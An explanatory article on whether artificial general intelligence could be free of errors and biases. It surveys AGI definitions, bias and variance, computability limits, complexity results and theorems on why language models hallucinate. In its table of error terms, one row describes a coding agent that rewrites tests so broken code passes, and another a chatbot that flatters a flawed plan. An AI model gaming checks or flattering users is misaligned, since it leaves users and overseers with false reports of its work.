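# Will artificial general intelligence be free of errors and biases?

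## What it would mean for an AI to be free of errors and biases

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, writing and learning new skills. Some researchers argue that the best current models already qualify, but many others disagree. Those models confidently state false things, repeat prejudices from the text they learned from, and occasionally fail at tasks they have completed before. It is an open question whether such faults will disappear as systems become more capable or whether some will remain at any level of ability.

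People disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what an intelligent machine is. Most of what people use intelligence for involves judging from partial information, as when a doctor diagnoses from a handful of symptoms or a shop assistant guesses what a customer meant. Anyone who does such things will sometimes be wrong. Multiplication is different, so even though a pocket calculator does it without error, a far better computer may not be as exact at everything else. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, said in a February 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The lecture is excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*.

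### Definitions of AGI set a human standard

None of the definitions of AGI in common use requires perfection, and in that sense they agree with Turing. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier proposals and replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The next two levels require performance at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level outperforms everyone. "Skilled" limits the comparison to people with the relevant ability, so they would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

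This scheme allows for error in two ways. A system has to do well only at "most" tasks, so it can do badly at some, and the people it is compared with also make mistakes. Even the top level ranks systems against people, not against the truth. Morris and colleagues list two chess programs, Stockfish and AlphaZero, as superhuman in their narrow field. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match in 2017, so Stockfish was still playing losing moves even though no human could beat it.

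*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reference person, the "well-educated adult", and explicitly rules out a superhuman aggregate of everything such adults collectively know. Its score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing. Of the two OpenAI models tested, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The score directly counts one type of error, hallucination, in which a model presents plausible but false statements as fact. Avoiding hallucination is worth four of the hundred points, and both models scored zero on it. A full score therefore requires a system to control hallucination, but only as well as an educated adult does.

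The newest of these frameworks still uses human performance as the standard, but tries to make it measurable. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting where each system falls in the human distribution for each of ten faculties. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using a human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that no system with finite resources could match people across so broad a range. If that is right, the definitions already set too high a standard, and freedom from error would be even harder to achieve.

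A human standard leaves room for dispute about how much error is too much. In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that the leading models of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models invented scholarly citations and court cases, perpetuated biases from their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but held that generality was what counted. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. In their view, fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which they called "a whole other project".

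The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the claim within a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), placing it in a long line of premature announcements. Morris and colleagues answered more specifically that a model that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct is general but not yet good enough. Even sceptics set a modest standard for reliability. Marcus's definition of AGI, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, requires reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

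The argument returned in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Chen told Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, that people often wrongly assume an AGI must be perfect, though no individual human is. The article compares hallucination to people's false memories and perceptual illusions, which they also often assert confidently. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Elisa Freschi objected that the models' mistakes are completely different in type from human ones. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is weak, whereas nobody can predict where a language model will go wrong. That last claim is too strong, since one can measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.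 Still, both objections seem relevant, because a count of errors doesn't show what the errors are like or whether anyone can predict them.

### Three claims in one question

Someone who predicts that AGI will be "free of errors and biases" might mean that it will never be wrong, that it will be wrong less often than people, or that its mistakes will not lean in any particular direction. Different evidence is relevant to each of these claims.

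*It will never be wrong.* One confirmed mistake refutes this claim, and no amount of testing can establish it. If a system's true error rate is p, its chance of answering n independent questions without error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. A thousand correct answers in a row are therefore still compatible with an error rate of three per thousand. Establishing the claim would require a proof, and such proofs exist only for narrow, exactly defined tasks. A proof could also count against the claim by showing that no possible computer can correctly answer every question of some class. A system could satisfy the claim by answering "I don't know" to everything, so the claim is only interesting for a system that also has to be useful.

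*It will be wrong less often than people.* Testing this claim means comparing the AI with people, and the result depends heavily on how the comparison is made. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The choice of people also matters. A system might make fewer mistakes on a tax return than the median adult but more than an accountant.

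Self-driving cars show why this claim is often the one that matters in practice. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible, hold that such cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that they cannot achieve it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that human drivers do not have it either. He suggests asking whether the total number of serious accidents is lower, not whether it is zero. He grants that the cars may introduce new kinds of accidents while removing old ones.

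According to *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025), people can guess fairly easily when and where a human will make a mistake, typically at the edge of what the person knows, but AI mistakes are weird. Chatbots have told people to eat rocks and add glue to pizza, for example. Existing safeguards, such as a second signature on a large payment, developed in response to human mistakes. A system that makes half as many errors as the people it replaced could therefore do more damage if its errors occur where nobody is checking.

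*Its mistakes will not lean in any direction.* One can test this by repeating a task many times, or running many similar cases, and looking at how the errors are distributed. Counting the errors reveals little about whether they are systematic. Suppose a loan-approval system errs in 1% of cases, always by refusing creditworthy applicants from one part of town, while human officers err in 5% of cases, more or less at random. The system is more accurate than the officers but has a systematic error that they lack. By contrast, a program that guesses people's ages and is typically ten years off, too high as often as too low, has no systematic error, even though most people would guess more accurately.

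### Kinds of bias and error

The word "bias" has several technical meanings, and arguments about unbiased AI often switch between them. In statistics it means systematic error, a mistake that recurs in the same direction, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy every morning. Social bias is an unjustified difference in how a system describes or treats groups of people. Melbourne Business School's *Five ways GenAI is like a deeply flawed human* gives the example of image generators, which typically produce white men when asked for surgeons and younger women when asked for nurses. Which differences count as unjustified depends on a criterion of fairness, and the criteria can conflict. Cognitive bias is a regular departure from a standard of good reasoning. Patients are more willing to accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, and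 language models' answers also change with the framing of the prompt. Inductive bias, unlike the others, need not be a fault. It consists of the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data, as when a child who has met three barking dogs expects the fourth to bark.

An error is a failure to meet some standard. For a factual question, the standard is the truth. For most other work, it is a specification of what the system should do, given as instructions, a reward or a test score. The table lists the other terms for ways of going wrong, with an ordinary example of each.

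| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The part of error that changes from one attempt to the next on the same task | A model adds up the same receipts twice and gets two totals |
| Hallucination | A plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact | A chatbot cites a court case that never took place |
| Poor calibration | A mismatch between stated confidence and frequency of being right | A model says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets sixty right |
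| Reward hacking | Scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture | A coding agent rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes |
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice | A chatbot praises a business plan that has an obvious hole in it |
| Failure under distribution shift | An error that arises because the situation differs from those in training | A driving system that learned in a dry climate meets its first snow |
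| Brittleness | Sharp failure after a small or irrelevant change | A model solves a word problem, then fails when the names in it change |

### Error that no forecaster can remove

Some errors don't come from any defect in the system. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on heads at every toss, and it still loses 30% of the bets. Statisticians call this irreducible error. The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve on a problem.

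A perfect forecaster of a fair coin is well calibrated but still often wrong about individual tosses. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of p has an average squared error of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². A forecast of 50% makes the second term zero, but no forecast can bring the total below 0.25.

Whether an error is irreducible depends on what information the forecaster has. Someone who measured a coin's spin with a high-speed camera as it left the thumb might well predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy. A more capable system may find or ask for information that a weaker one would have done without, and so reduce some errors that had seemed irreducible. But it still needs that information. If a user asks for "a nice hotel" without saying what she likes, even a very clever system will not always pick the right one.

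### Bias and variance in numbers

For numerical predictions, one can split the remaining error exactly. Let Y be the outcome, with average value μ. Let X be the system's answer on a given run, with average value m over many runs. Then

expected squared error = E[(Y − X)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (m − μ)² + E[(X − m)²]

where E means "the average of". The three terms on the right are irreducible noise, squared bias and variance. To derive the formula, write Y − X as (Y − μ) + (μ − m) + (m − X), square it and take the average. The cross-products average to zero, provided that the random variation in the answers is independent of the variation in the outcomes.

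A train journey might last 28 minutes half the time and 32 minutes the other half, so that the average is 30 and the noise is 2² = 4. Two models estimate how long it takes. On each run, each model gives one of four equally likely answers.

| | Late-leaning model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers (minutes) | 33, 35, 37, 39 | 24, 28, 32, 36 |
| Average answer | 36 | 30 |
| Irreducible noise | 4 | 4 |
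| Squared bias | 36 | 0 |
| Variance | 5 | 20 |
| Expected squared error | 45 | 24 |

For instance, the variance of the late-leaning model's answers is the average of their squared distances from 36, which are 9, 1, 1 and 9.

The split matters because the remedies differ. Averaging a great many runs of the scattered model lowers its expected squared error from 24 to 4, the lowest possible value, but averaging lowers the late-leaning model's error only from 45 to 40. Someone has to compare the late-leaning model's answers with actual journeys to discover that they are six minutes too high, because repeated runs can't reveal this.

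In classical statistics, variance describes how much a model would change if it were retrained on fresh data. A language model's answers can vary even without retraining. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one system on one task can produce "wildly different results", especially when the task has many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this variation by holding the model fixed and usually running each question at least 30 times. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a preference for one particular wrong option, and variance is scatter across options. They use versions of the decomposition suited to such tasks, set the irreducible noise to zero, and report variance as a share of total error. In the train example, this share would be 5/41, or about 12%, for the late-leaning model and 100% for the scattered one. The share can rise while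 total error falls, if bias shrinks faster than variance, so it doesn't measure how good a model is.

### How developers make a current model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. The network takes in a passage from the internet, a book or computer code, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. At this stage, the network learns what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

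Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. People, or models standing in for them, rate its answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. On tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This is reinforcement learning, and developers also use it to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Hägele and colleagues point out that a language model does not pursue any goal before this stage. Training has to make it pursue goals and ensure that they are the goals people intended, and either can fail. In use, the model usually picks each fragment partly at random from its probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

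### Two expectations

Some people expect AI systems to make fewer errors as they become more capable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect future models to improve on those of 2023, in reliability among other things, as later computers improved on ENIAC. The strong form of this view is that a sufficiently capable system will notice and correct whatever mistakes its training left in it, leaving only irreducible error.

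The other expectation is that error persists. Sanctus (2025), in *Imperfection as a Constitutive Property of Artificial Intelligence*, takes one of the strongest forms of this view, treating imperfection as an element of intelligence that designers should use. Most people who expect error to persist need only a weaker claim, either that some source of error does not shrink as systems become more capable or that people keep giving better systems harder work. Since noise, bias and variance can change independently, each expectation might be right about some sources of error and wrong about others.

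## Questions that no computer can always answer correctly

In the 1930s, mathematicians proved that for some classes of question, every possible program either gets at least one answer wrong or fails to give one. This disproves one version of the prediction that AGI will never be wrong. The proof assumes nothing about how the program works, so better training or greater intelligence can't remove this limit. People who expect AI systems to go on making errors often cite this result, but it implies much less about everyday mistakes than some of them suggest.

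### The halting problem

The halting problem is to work out whether a given computer program will finish or run forever. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop if it finds them. For more than 350 years, nobody knew whether such a search would end. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that it would not.

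In 1936 Turing proved that no program can answer every question of this kind correctly. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes the text of any program and always replies either "stops" or "runs forever". One can then write a second program, Contrary, which contains a copy of the checker and works like this:

1. Contrary runs the checker on Contrary's own text.
2. If the reply is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
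3. If the reply is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Whichever reply the checker gives is wrong. Improving the checker doesn't help, because one can build a new Contrary around the improved version.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that every checker makes infinitely many errors, not just one. If a checker were wrong about only forty programs, a programmer could put the right answers for those forty in a table and have the checker look there first. The patched checker would never be wrong, which Turing showed to be impossible.

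### The diagonal argument

People rarely ask a chatbot whether a program will stop, but *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a similar argument about questions of any kind. It uses a method that Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper treats a language model as a function that takes a question and returns an answer, and the truth as another function, f, that gives each question its one correct answer. It defines hallucination as any mismatch between the two, so the word covers every kind of error.

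The first step is to list the models. The argument needs a list that a computer could generate entry by entry, and Xu and colleagues point out that all current models fit on one, because they all run within a certain kind of time limit. Each stage of a model's training gets its own entry. The second step is to list all possible questions. If the answers are whole numbers, the start of the resulting table might look like this:

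| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 2 | **9** | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | **6** |
| Truth, as constructed | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The last step is to construct f by adding one to each answer on the diagonal. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 is wrong about question 1, and so on, so every model makes at least one error.

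A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The true answer to question n is now one more than the largest answer that models 0 through n give to it. Models 0 and 1 answer question 1 with 7 and 2, so the true answer becomes 8. The bottom row is now 5, 8, 10, 7. Model 0 is wrong about every question, and model 50 is wrong about every question from question 50 onwards.

Xu and colleagues also apply the construction to any single model that a computer can run. A model therefore can't eliminate its errors by checking its own answers, since a model with a self-check is another such model, and one can construct an f for which it also makes errors.

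The proof picks the models first and constructs the truth, f, afterwards. A computer can generate the list of models and run them to work out f, so some program that isn't on the list answers every one of these questions correctly. The theorem therefore shows that no single model would be right whatever the truth turned out to be, but it doesn't identify any question that no computer can answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, in which every possible model is wrong infinitely often under one fixed standard of truth. No computer can work out the right answers under that standard.

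The construction does not require f to match real facts, such as those about sharks or tax law. If model 0 were a flawless encyclopedia, f would describe a world in which every entry was false. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, and that real models must therefore hallucinate. This argument works only if people ask the kinds of questions that no program can always answer correctly. Some such questions exist, including the halting problem and whether one statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") follows from another. A program that must always give a definite answer to these questions will sometimes be wrong. The theorem gives no reason to expect any mistakes on questions about history or medicine.

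### How often such errors occur

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still give wrong answers very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about only the first twenty questions is wrong about infinitely many, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

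Suzuki and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They describe a training method that, given enough examples, brings the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are. The examples must all be correct and must come from the same mix of questions that users will ask. The method memorises the answer to every question in the training data and returns a blank for anything else. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of just 20 characters, so nobody could collect enough examples to do this in practice. The theorem shows that the diagonal argument can't establish a minimum error rate above zero, but not that any model people could build will have a low error rate.

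Mohsin and colleagues overlook this distinction. They argue that every model fails on infinitely many inputs and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow. Their proof also contains a mistake. They match question k with the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. The construction by Xu and colleagues does guarantee infinitely many errors per model, but they can be as rare as those in the example above.

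Even on the halting problem, error rates can be low. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 programs from an international software-verification competition. The models had to predict whether each program would stop on every possible input. They were scored with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that always stop and 0.97 on those that may not, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.73 and 0.49. No program can solve the halting problem in general, but that limit applies equally to both models, so it can't explain why GPT-5 did so much better.

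These figures probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. The organisers need to know the right answer to each task, so the competition leaves out programs whose behaviour nobody has been able to determine. The models were also better at giving the right verdict than at justifying it. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program could run forever, it gave a description of an endless run that passed an automatic check only 41% of the time.

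### Other impossibility claims

Letting a model look things up can reduce its errors but cannot eliminate them. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, agree that a model on its own must hallucinate, but call looking things up an "absolute escape". Their proof treats the source that the model consults as an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that by definition returns the right answer, even to questions that no computer can answer. A model that copies an oracle's answers is never wrong. Real databases, however, have gaps and mistakes, and a model combined with a search engine is still a program, so Turing's argument applies to it.

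*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model's answer as the outcome of an auction among its internal components. When the components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: reporting the knowledge truthfully, adding no confidence beyond what the components supply, keeping every relevant component contributing, and giving the best answer the available knowledge supports.

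The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Karpowicz states that it doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail, or that any answer must be false. "Hallucination" here means unjustified confidence, so a confident guess counts as one even if it is correct. The result doesn't directly show whether an AGI would make mistakes.

### Declining to answer

The checker in Turing's proof has to reply "stops" or "runs forever". If it can also reply "don't know", the proof no longer shows that it must make an error. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, so the remaining question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

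The competition that Sultan and colleagues used awards one or two points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and it deducts 32 for wrongly reporting that a program always stops. The researchers ran each model ten times on each program and accepted a verdict only if the runs did not conflict. GPT-4o's score rose from −5,145 to 546, but it gave no verdict on 30% of the programs. GPT-5 abstained on only 3%.

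*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves a limit on systems that are never wrong. A system is *sound* if every definite answer it gives is right, and it *covers* a question if it answers yes or no. Suppose the right answer is yes for every question in a set A and no for every question in a set B. Suppose also that a program can list the members of each set, but no program can reliably sort the members of A from those of B. Logicians have long known that such pairs exist, and call them computably inseparable. The simplest case of Imamura's theorem is that no program that always replies can be sound and also cover every question in A and B.

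One such pair consists of two sets of programs that take a text as input. Set A contains the programs that print "yes" and stop when given their own text, and set B contains those that print "no" and stop when given theirs. The question about each program is whether it prints "yes" when given its own text. Anyone can answer this for a program in A or B by running it and waiting. Suppose that some system always replies "yes", "no" or "don't know", and correctly answers "yes" or "no" for every program in A and B. For all other programs, it may give any of the three replies.

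Someone can then write a program that runs this system on whatever text it receives, prints "no" if the system replies "yes", and prints "yes" if the system replies anything else. Someone can also run the program on its own text. If the system replies "yes", the program prints "no". If the system replies "no" or "don't know", the program prints "yes". The system fails to give the right answer in every case, so no such system can exist.

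A system that always replies and is never wrong must therefore decline some questions that it could have answered by waiting longer. It can't simply wait every time, because some programs never stop and no general rule can determine when to give up. It must decline infinitely many answerable questions. If it declined only finitely many, adding a table of the missing answers would produce a system that answers every answerable question correctly, which is impossible. But a table can always add some correct answers, so there is no best possible system, and more capable systems can keep covering more questions without ever covering them all.

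Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate. The result also does not apply to simpler subjects. For example, an algorithm can determine whether any statement about whole numbers is true if the statement involves addition but not multiplication.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar argument to conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. In this version, Contrary loops if the checker replies "stops" and otherwise stops. A checker that is never wrong can't reply "stops", so Contrary stops. Anyone who trusts the checker never to be wrong can therefore conclude that Contrary stops, but the checker can't give that answer.

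In this argument, "human-level" means able to solve every problem that a person can provably solve. Definitions of AGI require much less, and a system could fail on a program designed to defeat it and still qualify. The example also doesn't show that people can do something machines can't, because a second AI system that trusted the first could give the same two-line proof that Contrary stops.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of statements that a given machine can't prove, so human thought must be more than computation. A central objection, as Panigrahy and Sharan note, is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Like computers, people can also be asked questions they can't answer correctly. One example is "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", when only a yes or a no is allowed. Someone who says yes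 is wrong because her answer was not "no", and someone who says no is wrong because her answer was "no".

### Problems that would take too long

Even when an algorithm exists, it may be too slow to use. An extreme case is deciding whether statements about whole numbers that involve only addition are true. As Xu and colleagues note, the time any algorithm needs for statements of length n has been proven to grow at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)), where c is some positive constant. If c were 0.1, some statements 100 symbols long would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits.

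For many practical problems, nobody has proved anything so strong. The standard example is 3-SAT, which starts with a set of yes-or-no choices and a list of requirements. Each requirement names three options and is met if at least one of them is chosen. The task is to determine whether any set of choices meets every requirement. With 300 choices there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try, but a proposed solution is quick to check. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question was still open as of December 2026, though most experts expect the answer to be no.

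Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in the 1950s that people and organisations routinely face limits like these. They lack the time and information to find the best option, so they use rules of thumb and settle for something good enough. He called this bounded rationality, and it applies to machines too. No chess program can examine every continuation of a game, and even a superhuman one has to judge most positions by approximate rules that are sometimes wrong.

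Limited time doesn't by itself force a system to give a false answer. A system working on 3-SAT can check any solution before presenting it, and if it runs out of time it can report that it found none, without claiming that none exists. But in many jobs a system can't take longer or decline, so it has to risk a mistake. A self-driving car can't stop steering while it looks for the best route round a fallen tree. In such cases a more capable system still relies on shortcuts, though it can use better ones and so make fewer mistakes.

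Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in 2024 and argued that intractability prevents anyone from creating a human-like AI by machine learning. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a critique of their argument, describes the problem they consider. A developer can draw examples of situations paired with behaviour, and has to find a program, within a length limit, that behaves appropriately at least slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues call their claim that this problem is intractable the "Ingenia Theorem".

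The weak point is that a solution to the problem must work for any pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns with no structure that a learner could exploit. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and the theorem does not apply to it unless someone shows that it is one of the hard ones. Current language models already do far better than chance at many human tasks, which suggests that human behaviour is not one of them. The models do so partly because their inductive biases suit some patterns better than others.

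### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many arguments about intractability relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ in the worst case, where n is the number of choices. If it were true, each additional choice would multiply the worst-case time by some fixed factor.

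In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved the exponential time hypothesis false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced machine-checked proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Apart from minor factors, the running time is 2 raised to a power proportional to n × log log n / √(log n). As n grows very large, this power becomes a vanishingly small fraction of n.

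The refutation removes the support for many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". For example, the hypothesis implied that, for large k, trying every set of k people is essentially the best way to find k people in a group of n who all know each other. As Fortnow points out, such conclusions may still be true, but researchers now need another reason to believe them. The same goes for any argument that an AI must use fallible shortcuts because 3-SAT takes exponential time.

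The new algorithm does not affect the halting problem or the diagonal argument, since neither depends on an unproven assumption. Proven lower bounds, such as the one for statements about addition, also still hold. P ≠ NP could still be true, because the algorithm is faster than exponential but much slower than any fixed power of n. It also does not speed up every problem of this type. In Fortnow's examples, the best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) time to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target, and roughly 2ⁿ time to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many extra choices.

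OpenAI's algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every combination until a problem reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices and requirements, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a problem of that size.

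## Why language models state false facts, and whether they can stop

When a chatbot gets someone's birthday wrong, a likely cause is the way language models learn from text. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, learning this way produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. The limits of computation do not explain the wrong birthday, since any computer can store a date.

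### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Someone who has read a million people's birthdays is no better at guessing the next person's. Arithmetic is different, because a learner who picks up the rules can add numbers it has never seen together. They find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts like sums wrong.

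Turing devised a method that can be used to estimate, from the training text alone, how many arbitrary facts a model is missing. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about that person, in which case the remaining text does not contain the birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the text lacks.

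A model trained to predict more text of this kind would predict badly if it only repeated birthdays it had seen, because it would give no probability to a fifth of what people write. About 20% of a good predictor's birthday statements are therefore about people whose birthdays it has not seen. It has no information about those dates, so it picks them at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. This makes about 19.9% of its birthday statements false, even though all the text it learned from was true.

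Predicting text is different from stating facts. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that combines such predictions into an account of what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday will nearly always write something false.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if its probabilities match real text in the following sense. Take all the statements that the model generates with some probability z. Their average probability in real text must also be z. Their simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

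hallucination rate ≥ M − (miscalibration) − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. For birthdays, F/H is 1/364, so the third term is 0.82 and the bound says nothing useful. It has more force for facts such as who ate what, where and when, which have vastly more false versions than true ones.

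The bound also needs strong assumptions. Each document contains at most one fact, and, given the training text, all statements missing from that text are equally likely to be true. Real lunches break the second assumption, because some people eat the same thing every day and a model can learn their habits. Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions that tolerate some irregularity. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that one of these versions guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

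The theorem predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Books and articles appear repeatedly in catalogues, CVs and reference lists, so the theorem does not imply that a model will invent them. Fabricated citations must have some other cause, such as a model too small to remember every title.

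More training text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, roughly the same share of the distinct items appears exactly once however big the collection grows. But their bound depends on the number of these items divided by the total number of statements, counting repeats, and that fraction can still fall.

### From writing statements to classifying them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to errors of every kind and allowed for questions from users and the answer "I don't know". Their main idea is that a model can't reliably write valid statements unless it can, in effect, tell them from errors. Writing is therefore at least as hard as classifying, and researchers have studied classification errors for decades.

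The argument turns any language model into a classifier:

1. Divide all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors.
2. Make a test in which half the items come from real text, which is assumed to be valid, and half are errors picked at random, each with equal probability.
3. Label a statement "valid" if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, and "error" otherwise.

Then

share of the model's statements that are errors ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − V/E − δ

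Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the 1/E threshold and how often they occur in real text.

The classifier can wrongly accept an error or reject a valid statement. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, which means the model writes that error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

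Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements because 30% of real text falls below the threshold. It then makes mistakes on 15% of the test, since only half the test is real text. A calibrated model also writes below-threshold statements 30% of the time. Hardly any of these can be valid, because there are only V valid statements and the model writes each one below the threshold with a probability of at most 1/E, for a total of at most V/E. The rest of the 30% must be errors. In both cases, the model writes errors about twice as often as the classifier makes mistakes, apart from the two corrections.

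The theorem's bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the classifier misclassifies 50% of the items. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives the model an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

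For arbitrary facts in general, Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of the earlier bound. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. In the birthday example, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million. The corrections are then about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is nearly the best possible. With only a million training examples, the same formula would guarantee an error rate of just 7.7%.

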